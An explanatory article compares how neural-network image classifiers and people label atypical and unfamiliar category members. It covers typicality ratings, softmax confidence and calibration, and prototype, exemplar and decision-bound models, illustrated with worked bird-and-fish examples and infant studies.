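# How neural networks label atypical and unfamiliar members of a category, compared with people

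## What are typical, atypical and novel members of a category?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and chooses one label from a fixed list, such as "bird", "mammal" or "fish". Engineers train it by showing it correctly labeled pictures and adjusting its internal weights until its answers match the labels. Many everyday labels cover kinds that look quite different. "Bird" includes the wren, the ostrich and the penguin, and few collections of training pictures contain every kind in fair proportion. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people treat better and worse examples of a category. Machine-learning researchers have studied a related problem by testing networks on kinds that were left out of the training pictures.

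A network might learn "bird" from thousands of photographs of songbirds and a few dozen of penguins, and learn "mammal" and "fish" from separate collections. After training, it is shown a photograph of a kiwi, a flightless bird from New Zealand with shaggy, hair-like feathers and no visible tail. None of its training photographs included a kiwi.

Songbirds, penguins and kiwis are *subclasses*, kinds within a labeled category (some papers say "subtype" or "subpopulation"). "Bird" is a *coarse label* that all the subclasses share, so nothing in the training data marks the penguins as penguins. Songbirds and penguins are *seen* subclasses, while the kiwi is an *unseen* subclass because the network learned the label "bird" without any examples of kiwis. The *intended category* is everything the people who chose the label meant it to cover, whether or not it appears in the training data. Kiwis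 belong to the intended category, but the training pictures alone are not enough to show this, because those pictures fit both "bird" and "small feathered thing on a branch, or upright black-and-white thing on ice".

The penguin is an *atypical member* of the category, and the kiwi is a *novel member*, meaning a true member from a subclass absent from the training set. A novel member can look ordinary. If the set had left out finches, a finch would be novel too, though it closely resembles the songbirds in the set. Programs can fail even on ordinary-looking birds. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, an introductory psychology text, gives the example of a program that learns to classify robins, swallows and ducks as birds but may then fail to recognize a cardinal or a peacock.

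### Measuring typicality in people

*Typicality* is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. The most direct way to measure it is a goodness rating, in which people see the name of a category and a list of its members, and score each member from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, explained to their raters that a retriever is a very doggy dog and a Pekinese is less so, regardless of which one a person would rather own.

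Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, had 50 students rate how typical each of 30 birds was on a 7-point scale, where lower scores meant more typical. The dove was rated most typical, with a mean of 2.04, and the robin was close behind at 2.16. The duck scored 3.94, the chicken 4.32 and the vulture, the least typical, 4.74. Individual raters disagreed a good deal (the standard deviation for "duck" was about 2 points). The mean ratings for birds correlated less closely with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's earlier ratings (0.71) than those for clothing did (0.94). The ratings therefore give a dependable broad order, but not the exact place of any one bird.

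*Categorisation and Idealised Cognitive Models* (Evans and Green, 2006) reproduces part of Rosch's earlier list, which has the robin at the top. The duck, chicken, ostrich and emu are near the bottom, the penguin is second to last, and the bat, which is not a bird, is last. The bat can be rated on the same scale as birds because the instructions in Rosch and Mervis were to give a 7 to a very poor fit or to something that is not a member at all. A poor rating alone therefore cannot distinguish an atypical member, such as the penguin, which is fully a bird, from a non-member, such as the bat. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) makes the same distinction for images, which can look typical and still not match the request.

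Psychologists also measure typicality by asking people to name members of a category. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which participants get a category label and write down as many members as they can, typically in 30 seconds. An item's typicality is the share of participants who name it. The most widely cited lists of this kind date from 1969, when Battig and Montague collected answers from 442 American students for 56 categories, according to *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*. Naming probably reflects how readily a word comes to mind as well as how good an example the item is, so the two measures may not agree on every item.

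Typical members of a category tend to share many attributes with other members. Rosch and Mervis asked 400 students to list the attributes of everyday objects, 20 from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), with 90 seconds for each object. They weighted each attribute by the number of objects in the category that had it, then added up the weights of each object's attributes to get its score. An object therefore scored high if it shared many attributes with many other members. These scores closely tracked people's ratings of how good an example of its category each object was, with rank correlations between 0.84 (vegetables) and 0.94 (weapons). The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had only 2. In a further experiment, typical members were also less strongly associated with other categories.

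Bird was not among the six categories, but birds show the same pattern. Evans and Green compare a robin with an ostrich on twelve attributes common among birds. Both lay eggs and have a beak, feathers, two wings and two legs. Only the robin is small, flies, sings and hops, and has short legs, a short tail and a short neck.

The correlation shows which items people find typical, but not how they decide what to call a new item. Prototype, exemplar and decision-bound models are three families of psychological theory that give competing accounts of that decision.

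### Three meanings of "atypical"

Papers on neural networks often use "atypical" to mean something other than "rated by people as a poor example of the category". *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) opens with the penguin, psychologists' standard example of an atypical bird, and then gives two definitions of atypicality, both based on the training data.

By one definition, a class is more atypical the less often it occurs. Its score is −log P(*y*), where P(*y*) is the share of examples with label *y*. A label on half the examples scores 0.7, and a label on one in a hundred scores 4.6. But the formula counts labels, and in the bird network penguins and songbirds share the label "bird", so the score can't show whether penguins are rare. To apply the formula to subclasses, someone has to know which subclass each picture shows.

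The other definition is based on distance. The network turns each picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers usually taken from the layer just before the output. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit a bell-shaped distribution to the training embeddings of each class, and call a new picture atypical if it is improbable under all of these distributions. This measure applies to individual pictures as well as to kinds of thing. One of their examples is an origami hog. By the same reasoning, the embedding of an origami robin could be far from those of other birds, although robins are among the most typical birds.

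People's ratings of how typical an animal is do not always match how common it is. The mallard, a common wild duck, was the most observed animal species in the 2026 City Nature Challenge, an event in which people around the world record the wildlife they find, according to City Nature Challenge's *CNC 2026 Global Results Infographic* (2026), which counts about 3 million observations from 754 cities. The mallard was also the first species to pass 100,000 verifiable observations on iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify such records. In a forum thread there, *A hundred thousand Mallards*, one user remarks that the identification apps draw on these pictures, so the mallard is the one species they should never get wrong. A network that learns from such a collection sees many mallards, but Uyeda and Mandler's raters considered the duck a poor example of a bird, ranking it 25th of 30.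 The blue jay could show the opposite pattern. American students rated it second, but a collection of photographs from New Zealand gardens would hold few or none.

The comparison is imperfect because the raters judged words, while the network classifies pictures. They gave "thrush" a rating of 4.20, far less typical than "robin", although the American robin is a thrush. Raters may have judged some birds atypical more because the word was unfamiliar than because the bird looks unusual.

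Distance in the embedding is not a substitute for human judgment either. Vemuri and colleagues ranked the items in each category by how close their embeddings lay to the category average, then compared that ranking with one from human naming. For the vision models, the average rank correlation over 27 categories ranged from about 0.01 to 0.15, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. From here on, an "atypical member" is a true member of the category that people rate a poor example or that is rare in the training data, with the sense stated each time. Results based on distance in the embedding are labeled separately.

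### From a picture to a confidence

The bird network receives the picture as a grid of numbers, which successive layers transform into the embedding. The last layer computes one raw score per label, the *logit*, by multiplying each number in the embedding by a learned weight for that label and adding up the results. A function called *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

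Suppose the kiwi's logits are 3 for "bird", 1 for "mammal" and 0 for "fish". Raising *e* to each logit gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network labels the kiwi "bird", and its *confidence* is 0.84, the probability of the label it gives.

The probabilities always sum to one over the listed labels and depend only on the differences between logits. If all three logits were lower by 2, the evidence for every label would be weaker, but the confidence would still be 0.84. An ordinary softmax classifier has no built-in way to answer "none of these" or "bird, but of a kind unlike any in training".

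Confidence is useful if it matches how often the network is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A network that meets this standard at every level of confidence is *calibrated*. To measure how far a network falls short, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. This average is the *calibration error* (also called expected calibration error, or ECE).

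Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through an example with nine predictions about cats, dogs and toads, six of them correct. With bins 0.2 wide, three of the bins have something in them:

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

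The weighted average of the gaps is 0.104. A perfectly calibrated network would score 0.

*Overconfidence* is mean confidence minus accuracy, when that difference is positive. Over all nine predictions, mean confidence is 0.716 and accuracy is 0.667, so overconfidence is 0.049, about half the calibration error. The calibration error is larger because it counts gaps in both directions, and accuracy is higher than confidence in the middle bin. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the two measures are equal.

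Calibration error changes with the number of bins used to compute it. It can also be 0 for a useless classifier. Pavlovic gives the example of a program that answers "cat" for every picture with confidence 0.7, which has a calibration error of 0 if 7 of 10 pictures show cats. Calibration error should therefore be reported with accuracy.

Guo and colleagues found that a deep network from the mid-2010s was more accurate than a small network designed in 1998 but heavily overconfident, while the older network was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Good calibration on typical birds, such as songbirds, still doesn't guarantee good calibration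 on atypical ones, such as kiwis.

### When a right answer exists

A photograph of a toaster would also be unfamiliar to the bird network. None of the network's labels applies to a toaster, so the best it can do is report low confidence, which lets another part of the system reject the picture. Machine-learning researchers call the task of catching such inputs out-of-distribution detection. The kiwi does have a correct label, "bird", so a system that rejects the kiwi along with the toaster misses a correct answer.

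Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, define the distinction precisely. They divide subclasses, each belonging to one coarse category, into seen and unseen, so that every coarse category has some of both. The network trains only on the seen subclasses. At test time, its answer counts as correct if the coarse label is right, and it doesn't have to name the unseen subclass. The same target makes sense for systems that do name subclasses. *Arbor* (2026), which tests classifiers that assign both fine and broad labels, treats the broader class as the ideal prediction for a subclass held out of training. By that standard, a system that has learned dozens of bird species but not the kiwi should label a kiwi "bird" rather than choose the species that looks most similar.

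The network might call the kiwi a bird only if the kiwi's embedding is close enough to those of songbirds or penguins, in which case it would fail to label some birds correctly. Or it might have learned something that holds for birds in general. We cannot tell which from a single correct answer, because the kiwi's embedding may happen to be close enough to a penguin's.

The other question is whether confidence falls along with accuracy. Su and colleagues compare the drop in accuracy between seen and unseen subclasses with the drop in mean confidence. For example, a network might be right on 90% of familiar birds and 60% of unfamiliar ones, with a mean confidence of 0.90 on the familiar birds. If its mean confidence on the unfamiliar birds fell to 0.60, a user could at least see that something had changed. If it fell only to 0.85, the network would be overconfident by 25 points on those birds,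 and nothing in its output would give a user reason to check.

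## How do prototype and exemplar theories decide what to call a new item?

Prototype, exemplar and decision-bound models all place each item in a *psychological space*, where items that people find similar lie close together. Each axis is a way items differ, such as size or color. To label a new item, a prototype model compares it with the average member of each category, an exemplar model compares it with every stored member, and a decision-bound model checks which side of a boundary it falls on.

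An example with a single axis, how aquatic an animal is, shows how much the answers of prototype and exemplar theories can differ. Three songbirds are at 1, 2 and 3, a penguin is at 9, and three fish are at 11, 12 and 13. A learner has seen these seven animals with their labels and then meets a new seabird at 9.5. The positions are made up, but the formulas are those of the published models.

### Similarity, attention and the ratio rule

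Prototype and exemplar models turn distance into similarity with the same formula:

similarity = exp(−*c* × distance)

Here exp means the constant *e* raised to the power in the brackets. The number *c* is the *sensitivity*, and raising it makes similarity fall off faster with distance. Two items at the same position have a similarity of 1. If *c* is 1, similarity drops to 0.37 at a distance of 1, to 0.08 at 2.5 and to 0.0006 at 7.5. The psychologist Roger Shepard gave the main argument for this curve, which is that in many sets of data, the tendency to treat a new stimulus like a learned one fell roughly exponentially with the distance between them.

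If the map has several axes, the distance is a weighted sum of the differences:

distance = *w*₁ × (difference on axis 1) + *w*₂ × (difference on axis 2) + …

The weights stand for attention and add up to 1. A person who sorts cards by color alone has a weight of 1 on color and 0 on everything else. (Researchers use this sum for features that people can easily attend to one at a time, and ordinary straight-line distance for features that people tend to perceive as a whole.)

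The *ratio rule* then turns similarities into probabilities:

P("bird") = similarity to birds / (similarity to birds + similarity to fish)

Softmax gives exactly the ratio rule if the logit for each label is the logarithm of the item's similarity to that category.

### Three ways to use the training examples

The prototype model owes much to an experiment that Michael Posner and Steven Keele published in 1968. People learned to classify patterns that were distortions of a prototype they had not seen. According to the abstract, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, they later classified the unseen prototype more easily than other new patterns from the same category. People who had learned from more varied patterns were also better at classifying highly distorted new ones. Posner and Keele concluded that people extract information about the prototype very efficiently, but couldn't tell whether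 this happens during learning or only when the prototype first appears.

In *Pattern Recognition and Categorization*, Reed (1972) compared one probability model and three distance models across four experiments. The most common strategy was to form a prototype for each category and compare new patterns with it, giving more weight to the features that best separated the categories. In the notation above, an item's similarity to "bird" is exp(−*c* × distance to the average bird).

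Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people judge a new item only by the stored examples it brings to mind. A new item's similarity to "bird" is the sum of exp(−*c* × distance) over every stored bird. In four experiments with geometric shapes and drawn faces, this account fit the data better than models that add up the evidence from each feature separately, including prototype models.

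Medin and Schaffer multiplied the similarities on separate features instead of adding them. A mannequin matches a person on many features, but its near-zero similarity on "alive" makes the whole product close to zero. Multiplication also gives an item a higher score for being very similar to one stored member and dissimilar to another than for being moderately similar to both. If each mismatched feature halves the similarity, an item that differs from one member on one feature and from another on three scores 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. An item that differs from both on two features scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

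Robert Nosofsky extended this theory to continuous scales in 1986 and called the result the generalized context model. Nosofsky (1988) notes in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* that the exponential formula with weighted-sum distances reproduces Medin and Schaffer's multiplication. The model also multiplies each stored member's similarity by how often that member appeared in training.

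F. Gregory Ashby and colleagues developed decision-bound models, in which the learner divides the map into regions, one for each label. The learner gives a new item the label of the region where it appears to lie, without comparing it with examples at that point. Perception is noisy, so an item near the boundary may appear on either side at different times. The answers are probabilistic because of this noise, not because of a ratio of similarities.

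### Labeling the seabird

The average bird, including the penguin, is at 3.75, and the average fish is at 12. The seabird is 5.75 from the average bird and 2.5 from the average fish, so its similarities to those averages are 0.003 and 0.082. In the prototype model, the probability of labeling it a bird is therefore 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.082), or about 0.04.

In the exemplar model, a single atypical member is enough to change the label. The three songbirds contribute almost nothing, but the penguin is only 0.5 away from the new item and contributes 0.607. The birds' total is 0.609, against 0.335 for the three fish, so the probability of "bird" is about 0.64.

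If the decision-bound model's boundary is at 10, halfway between the closest bird and the closest fish, and the perceptual noise has a standard deviation of 1, the seabird appears on the bird side 69% of the time.

| Model | P("bird") with the penguin | P("bird") without the penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| Exemplar | 0.64 | 0.007 |
| Decision bound | 0.69 | 0.006 |

Without the penguin, every model labels the seabird a fish with more than 99% confidence. The prototype and exemplar models give exactly the same confidence because the songbirds and the fish are now evenly spaced groups of three, and the seabird lies outside both. The exemplar model stores each example separately, but this makes no difference if none of them is close to the new item.

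The prototype model gives the penguin a probability of only 0.10 of being a bird, even though the penguin was in its training set. The exemplar model gives it 0.83, mostly because the penguin perfectly matches its own stored record. But a stored penguin can be too rare to help the exemplar model label the seabird. If the penguin came up a tenth as often in training as each of the other animals, the model's probability of "bird" for the seabird would fall from 0.64 to 0.16.

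Changing how much attention the models give each feature can affect the label as much as including the penguin does. Suppose the penguin is left out again and we add an axis for feathers, on which every bird, including the seabird, scores 10 and every fish scores 0. With attention split evenly between the two axes, both the prototype and exemplar models call the seabird a bird with probability 0.92. With all attention on "how aquatic", the probability falls back to 0.007. Both models label all six training animals correctly in either case, so accuracy on those animals gives a learner no reason to prefer feathers.

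### The novelty that the ratio rule discards

Without the penguin, the seabird's summed similarity to all stored items is about 0.34, compared with 1.74 for a typical fish at 12. The low total indicates that the seabird is unlike anything in training, but the ratio rule divides by that total, so the answer doesn't reflect how unfamiliar the seabird is. An item at 20, far beyond any fish, has a total of only 0.001, yet the rule labels it "fish" with even higher confidence than it does the seabird.

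| Item | Summed similarity | Confidence in "fish", ratio rule | Confidence in "fish", softmax on the sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fish, at 12 | 1.74 | 99.99% | 85% |
| Seabird, at 9.5 | 0.34 | 99.3% | 58% |
| Unknown item, at 20 | 0.001 | 99.995% | 50% |

The last column uses the sums of similarities directly as logits, as in ALCOVE, John Kruschke's 1992 neural-network version of the exemplar model. (ALCOVE learns a weight for each stored example, and the table sets them all to 1.) For an item far from every stored example, both sums approach zero and the model's confidence falls to chance. Wills, in *Models of Categorization*, treats the mechanisms for gathering evidence and making the decision as separate components of a model. Here the stored examples and the similarity formula stay the same, so only the decision step determines whether the model is confident about an item unlike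 anything it has stored.

People seem able to use an item's summed similarity to all the examples they remember, which the ratio rule discards. Nosofsky proposed that they use it to judge whether they have seen the item before, but classify the item by its relative similarity to each category. An isolated item that is still much closer to one category than to another should therefore feel unfamiliar but be easy to classify.

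One test of the proposal used data from a 1977 experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, in which people learned to sort descriptions of individuals into two clubs by age, education and marital status. The learners were most confident when classifying the perfectly typical member, whom they had never seen, but they were most confident of recognizing certain less typical members who had come up often. Researchers had taken this pattern as evidence that people store something more abstract than examples, but Nosofsky reproduced it with a model that used only stored examples. With one adjustable number, the model's predictions had rank correlations of 0.95 with people's classification ratings and 0.94 with their recognition ratings. The model put the unseen typical member in the right club with probability 0.87, against 0.78 for the frequent member, even though the typical member's summed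 similarity to the stored examples was much lower (5.5 against 14.9).

However, people can classify an item correctly even when it seems unfamiliar. In 1986 Janet Metcalfe and Ronald Fisher found that people were barely better at classifying dot patterns they believed they had seen than patterns they believed were new. Nosofsky ran 10,000 simulated versions of the experiment with an exemplar model and found no relation between recognition and classification. An item between two categories can feel familiar and be hard to classify. Low total similarity therefore shows that an item is far from the training examples, but not that its label is wrong.

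An item's summed similarity to the members of a single category can also serve as a measure of its typicality. In the bird example, the songbird at 2 has a summed similarity to birds of 1.74 and the penguin has 1.00, so the penguin is a poorer example of a bird. Nosofsky applied this idea to a 1982 experiment by Lyle Bourne, in which stimuli with only one of two critical features always belonged to a concept and stimuli with both belonged only some of the time. When stimuli with both features belonged 75% of the time, people preferred them as examples of the concept in 71% of comparisons with single-feature stimuli, even though late in training they classified them as members only 79% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for single-feature stimuli. Summed similarity accounted for 96% of the variation in people's preferences across the experiment's five conditions.

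### Which model fits people better?

By the 1990s most researchers favored exemplar models. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, argued that the design of the typical experiment favored these models. It used categories that were hard to tell apart and had only about four items each, few enough to memorize easily. Researchers also tested the models on performance at the end of long training, when people had seen the same few items many times.

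Smith and Minda gave 32 students two categories of seven nonsense words each, such as variants of "gafuzi" and "wysero", and fit prototype and exemplar models to each person's answers at successive stages of 392 trials. For half the students, every word shared most of its letters with its own category's prototype. For the other half, each category had one atypical member, an exception that shared five of its six letters with the other category's prototype. A prototype model that weights every letter equally predicts that people will classify these exceptions correctly only about 17% of the time.

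To score a model, Smith and Minda summed the squared differences between its predictions and a person's answers, so a lower score is better. Over the first three of seven stages, the prototype model scored 0.49 against 0.54 for the exemplar model on categories with exceptions, and 0.46 against 0.54 on those without. These margins are small, but about as large as the average advantage Nosofsky had reported for exemplar models across 13 earlier studies. Smith and Minda also simulated 500 learners who used only prototypes, and the prototype model's advantage was about the same for these simulated learners as for the students.

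In a second experiment with longer training (560 trials), the exemplar model overtook the prototype model. Over the last three stages, it scored 0.30 against the prototype model's 0.65 on categories with exceptions, and 0.20 against 0.43 on those without (lower is better). The prototype model's early advantage was statistically significant here only for the categories with exceptions. When Smith and Minda used small, poorly separated categories, like those in earlier studies, the exemplar model did better from the start. They concluded that people often begin with prototypes and come to rely on memorized examples, at a pace that depends on the categories.

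Exemplar theorists replied that an advantage for prototypes need not mean that people store them. Nosofsky and Johansen (2000) pointed out that a prototype is often similar to many training examples, while a given example may be highly similar only to itself. They also argued that similarity changes as people shift their attention and become more sensitive to differences. For example, with the penguin in training, the exemplar model calls the seabird a bird with probability 0.48 when sensitivity, *c*, is 0.5, and 0.86 when *c* is 2. At low sensitivity, the model distinguishes less between its examples, and its answer moves toward that of the prototype model.

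This reply doesn't fully account for Smith and Minda's early results, because their exemplar model's attention weights and sensitivity were already free to vary at each stage. Sensitivity did rise steadily with training, but the prototype model still fit better at first. Exemplar theorists also defended a further adjustment, which raises each category's summed similarity to a power before applying the ratio rule. A power of 2 would move the seabird's probability of being a bird from 0.64 to 0.77. The adjustment lets an exemplar model give firmer answers without changing what it stores, but it also makes the two models harder to tell apart, since a poor fit may result from the decision rule rather than the stored examples.

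Exemplar theory also left some results unexplained. When Nosofsky fit the exemplar model to Metcalfe and Fisher's dot patterns, it correctly predicted that people would most often "recognize" the prototypes, which they had never seen. But it predicted a rate of 66%, and the actual rate was 73%. Nosofsky suggested that noise in people's memories of the examples might explain the difference.

Decision-bound models are another rival, and they sometimes can't be distinguished from the others. Maddox and Ashby (1993), in *Comparing decision bound and exemplar models of categorization*, fit both kinds of model to people's choices about categories whose members followed bell-shaped distributions. When the best possible boundary between categories was a straight line, a decision-bound model and an exemplar model with less random responding described those choices about equally well.

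The experiments provide good evidence that people can learn exceptions that a single average would mislabel, at least after enough practice with a small set of items. They provide weaker evidence about what people store, because quite different stored information can lead to the same choices. Most of the test items were also close variants of the training items, so the results provide little evidence about how people label a new item that is far from every training item, as the seabird is when the penguin is left out.

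### Several prototypes, or rules with exceptions

A category can have more than one prototype. Suppose songbirds have a prototype at 2 and penguins have one at 9, with equal weight. The seabird's similarity is then 0.607 to "bird" and 0.082 to "fish", so the probability of "bird" is 0.88. This model stores less information than an exemplar model but doesn't average the penguin in with the songbirds.

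In *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) describe how these models are mathematically related, then fit some of them to people's labels for photographs. Each model can be read as an estimate of how a category's members are spread over the map. A prototype model fits one simple cloud around the average, an exemplar model places a small cloud around every member, and mixture models can use any number of clouds in between. Some statistical methods can also add clouds as the data grow, so that a learner starts with one prototype for birds and adds another after seeing enough penguins.

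In other models, such as RULEX, which Nosofsky and two colleagues published in 1994, people look for a simple rule and memorize the items that break it. In the bird example, the rule could be "above 7 is a fish", and the penguin at 9 would be the stored exception. The seabird is then labeled a fish if an exception must match the penguin exactly, or a bird if a close match is enough.

Smith and Minda checked whether rules could explain their early results. Even the best rule based on two letters fit worse than the prototype model, scoring 1.14 against 0.50 on categories with exceptions and 0.88 against 0.43 on those without, so their students were probably not using such a rule. But Johansen and Palmeri (2002), in *Are There Representational Shifts During Category Learning?*, tracked how individual learners classified critical new items during training, and found that the patterns varied between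 people.

None of these combinations labels the penguin a bird if the only birds the learner has seen are the three songbirds and it attends only to how aquatic an animal is. Without a penguin in training, the learner can't form a second bird prototype or remember an exception.

### When the last layer of a network is a prototype model

The last layer of an image classifier is *linear*, meaning that each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, usually plus a constant for each label. Under certain conditions, this layer does exactly what a prototype model does, with the embedding as the map.

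The equivalence holds for the version of the prototype model that uses squared straight-line distance. Let *x* be the embedding of the new item and *m* the average embedding of a category. The logarithm of the similarity is −*c*‖*x* − *m*‖², where the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. Multiplied out, this becomes:

−*c*‖*x*‖² + 2*c*(*m* · *x*) − *c*‖*m*‖²

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The term −*c*‖*x*‖² is the same for every category, so it doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. The remaining terms form a linear layer with weights 2*c* × *m* and the constant −*c*‖*m*‖².

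With songbirds averaging 2, fish averaging 12 and *c* set to 0.1, this layer gives the seabird a logit of 3.4 for "bird" and 8.4 for "fish". The difference of 5 gives "bird" a probability of 0.007, as before. The cancelled term is the only one that depends on *x* alone, so the layer loses some information about how far the item is from everything familiar.

The layer gives the correct probabilities if the embeddings of each category form a round, bell-shaped cloud, the clouds are all the same size (equal spherical spread), and all categories are equally common. If some categories are more common, only the constants change. If the clouds are all stretched in the same way, the boundary between two categories is still flat, and the stretching works like a set of attention weights. Battleday and colleagues describe their own network's softmax layer as equivalent to a simple classifier that assumes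 bell-shaped categories.

The equivalence no longer holds if some categories are more varied than others. With the penguin included, the birds have a standard deviation of 3.1 and the fish have one of 0.8. A classifier that fits a bell curve to each category, with the same averages as before but these unequal spreads, calls the seabird a bird with probability 0.84, compared with 0.04 for the basic prototype model. The bell-curve classifier would also call an item at 16 a bird, because 16 is fewer standard deviations from the average bird than from the average fish. The range labeled "fish" then has "bird" on both sides, which a linear layer with a single boundary on this scale cannot reproduce.

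A linear layer also doesn't have to use the category averages. Training adjusts its weights to get the labels right, and any layer that labels all seven animals correctly must put its boundary between 9 and 11. The prototype model puts its boundary at 7.9, halfway between the two averages, and mislabels the penguin. A boundary at 10 is also halfway between two points, such as 8 and 12, but 8 is not the average bird. A linear output layer is therefore a decision-bound model with flat boundaries, and it is a prototype model in the psychologists' sense only if its weights correspond to the category averages.

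The earlier layers also matter because they determine where each picture lies in the embedding. If training moves penguins next to songbirds, a single average can represent both, and a prototype rule in the last layer will label the penguins correctly. Whether a kiwi or an unfamiliar seabird is also placed near them depends on which features these layers have learned to use.

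## How do people label atypical and unfamiliar members?

Psychologists tested prototype and exemplar models mostly on dot patterns, nonsense words and geometric shapes, which people know nothing about when an experiment starts. People already know a good deal about real categories such as birds, fruit and furniture. Experiments with these categories show how people label atypical members such as chickens and ostriches, and whether similarity is enough to explain those labels.

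### Slow answers and unstable ones

People are faster and more accurate at confirming that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is a bird. Eleanor Rosch reported this difference for both children and adults in 1973. Michael McCloskey pointed out in 1980 that typical members tend to have more familiar names, which may explain some of the difference. Still, nearly everyone eventually agrees that a chicken is a bird.

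People label borderline items less consistently than clear ones. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked people whether items belonged to everyday categories, then asked them the same questions in a later session. People agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and changed roughly a fifth of their answers on such items between sessions.

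People changing their own answers is stronger evidence against sharp category boundaries than people disagreeing with each other. If each person had a sharp boundary for "furniture" in a slightly different place, people would disagree with each other, but each would give the same answer twice.

### Odd numbers and the threshold account

Typicality ratings alone do not show that category membership comes in degrees, because people also give graded ratings to members of categories they consider all-or-nothing. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, collected ratings for categories that have exact definitions. On a 7-point scale where 1 is the best score, people rated the number 3 as 1.6 and the number 447 as 3.7 as examples of an odd number. They rated a mother a better example of a female (1.7) than a comedienne (4.5). When the researchers asked people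 whether it made sense to rate odd numbers by how much they belonged to the category, everyone said no, but the same people then rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

Graded typicality ratings are therefore not evidence that membership is graded. One explanation is that people have two kinds of knowledge about a category, a definition that settles membership and a looser picture of what members are usually like. The psychologist James Hampton has defended a simpler account, in which people judge both typicality and membership on a single scale of similarity. In his account, a typicality rating depends on where the item falls on the scale, and a membership judgment depends only on whether the item is above a threshold.

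As a made-up example of how this could work, suppose the threshold for "bird" is 5 and a person's sense of an item's similarity to birds varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 1.

| Item | Similarity to birds | Chance of answering "bird" | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 9 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| Penguin | 7 | 98% | 4% |
| Feathered dinosaur | 5 | 50% | 50% |
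| Bat | 3 | 2% | 4% |

People call both robins and penguins birds almost every time, even though the two are as far apart on the scale as penguins and dinosaurs. Only items near the threshold produce the unstable answers that McCloskey and Glucksberg found.

*Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) used McCloskey and Glucksberg's data to test whether typicality and membership depend on a single scale. If they do, the share of people who accept an item as a member should rise steadily with its typicality. It mostly did, but some items departed from this pattern systematically. Further data showed that typicality ratings also reflect how unfamiliar an item is and what people associate with it, neither of which has much to do with membership.

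The threshold account fits furniture better than it fits odd numbers. The number 447 looks far more like 448 than like 3, so no threshold on overall resemblance would group 447 with 3 without also including 448. People must be using a rule about the last digit, but similarity can still interfere. Gary Lupyan reported in 2013 that some educated adults classify 798 as odd, presumably because two of its digits are odd. He also found that people who could state the definition of a triangle sometimes rejected triangles with three unequal sides.

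### How infants extend their first words

If children learn a label mainly from typical members, they might at first apply it only to those. Meints, Plunkett and Harris (1999), in *When Does an Ostrich Become a Bird?*, tested this by tracking where infants looked. Each infant saw pictures of two things, such as a cow and a pig, on separate screens and heard a voice say to look at one of them by name. According to the parents, the infants understood the names of the things they were shown. Adults had rated most of the pictures beforehand on a scale where 7 was very atypical. The typical pictures averaged 1.85 and the atypical ones 4.16.

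After hearing the word, the 12-month-olds looked more at the named picture if it was typical, but not if it was atypical. The 18- and 24-month-olds looked more at the named picture in both cases. Meints and colleagues offered two explanations. Infants may have a category before they have a word for it, and the category may start out too narrow to include the ostrich. Or they may attach the word only to things they have heard called by it, in which case a 12-month-old would accept an ostrich as a bird after hearing someone call one a bird. A systematic record of how parents name things at these ages could have settled the matter, but there was none.

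The evidence for a change with age is weaker than it looks. *Becoming word meaning experts* (Weaver, Zettersten and Saffran, 2024) points out that the earlier experiment found a significant effect at 12 months for typical pictures but not for atypical ones, and did not report a significant difference between the two. The effect of typicality also did not change significantly with age.

Weaver, Zettersten and Saffran tested 84 infants aged 14 to 18 months on the words "dog", "bird", "cat" and "fish", with three typical and three atypical pictures for each word. They had published their plan of analysis in advance. When infants heard a word, they increased the share of time they spent looking at the named animal by 8.0 percentage points for typical animals and 6.5 points for atypical ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but a further test could not rule out an effect of typicality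 large enough to matter. Parents' reports of how often their infants had come across similar animals didn't predict how well the infants recognized each one.

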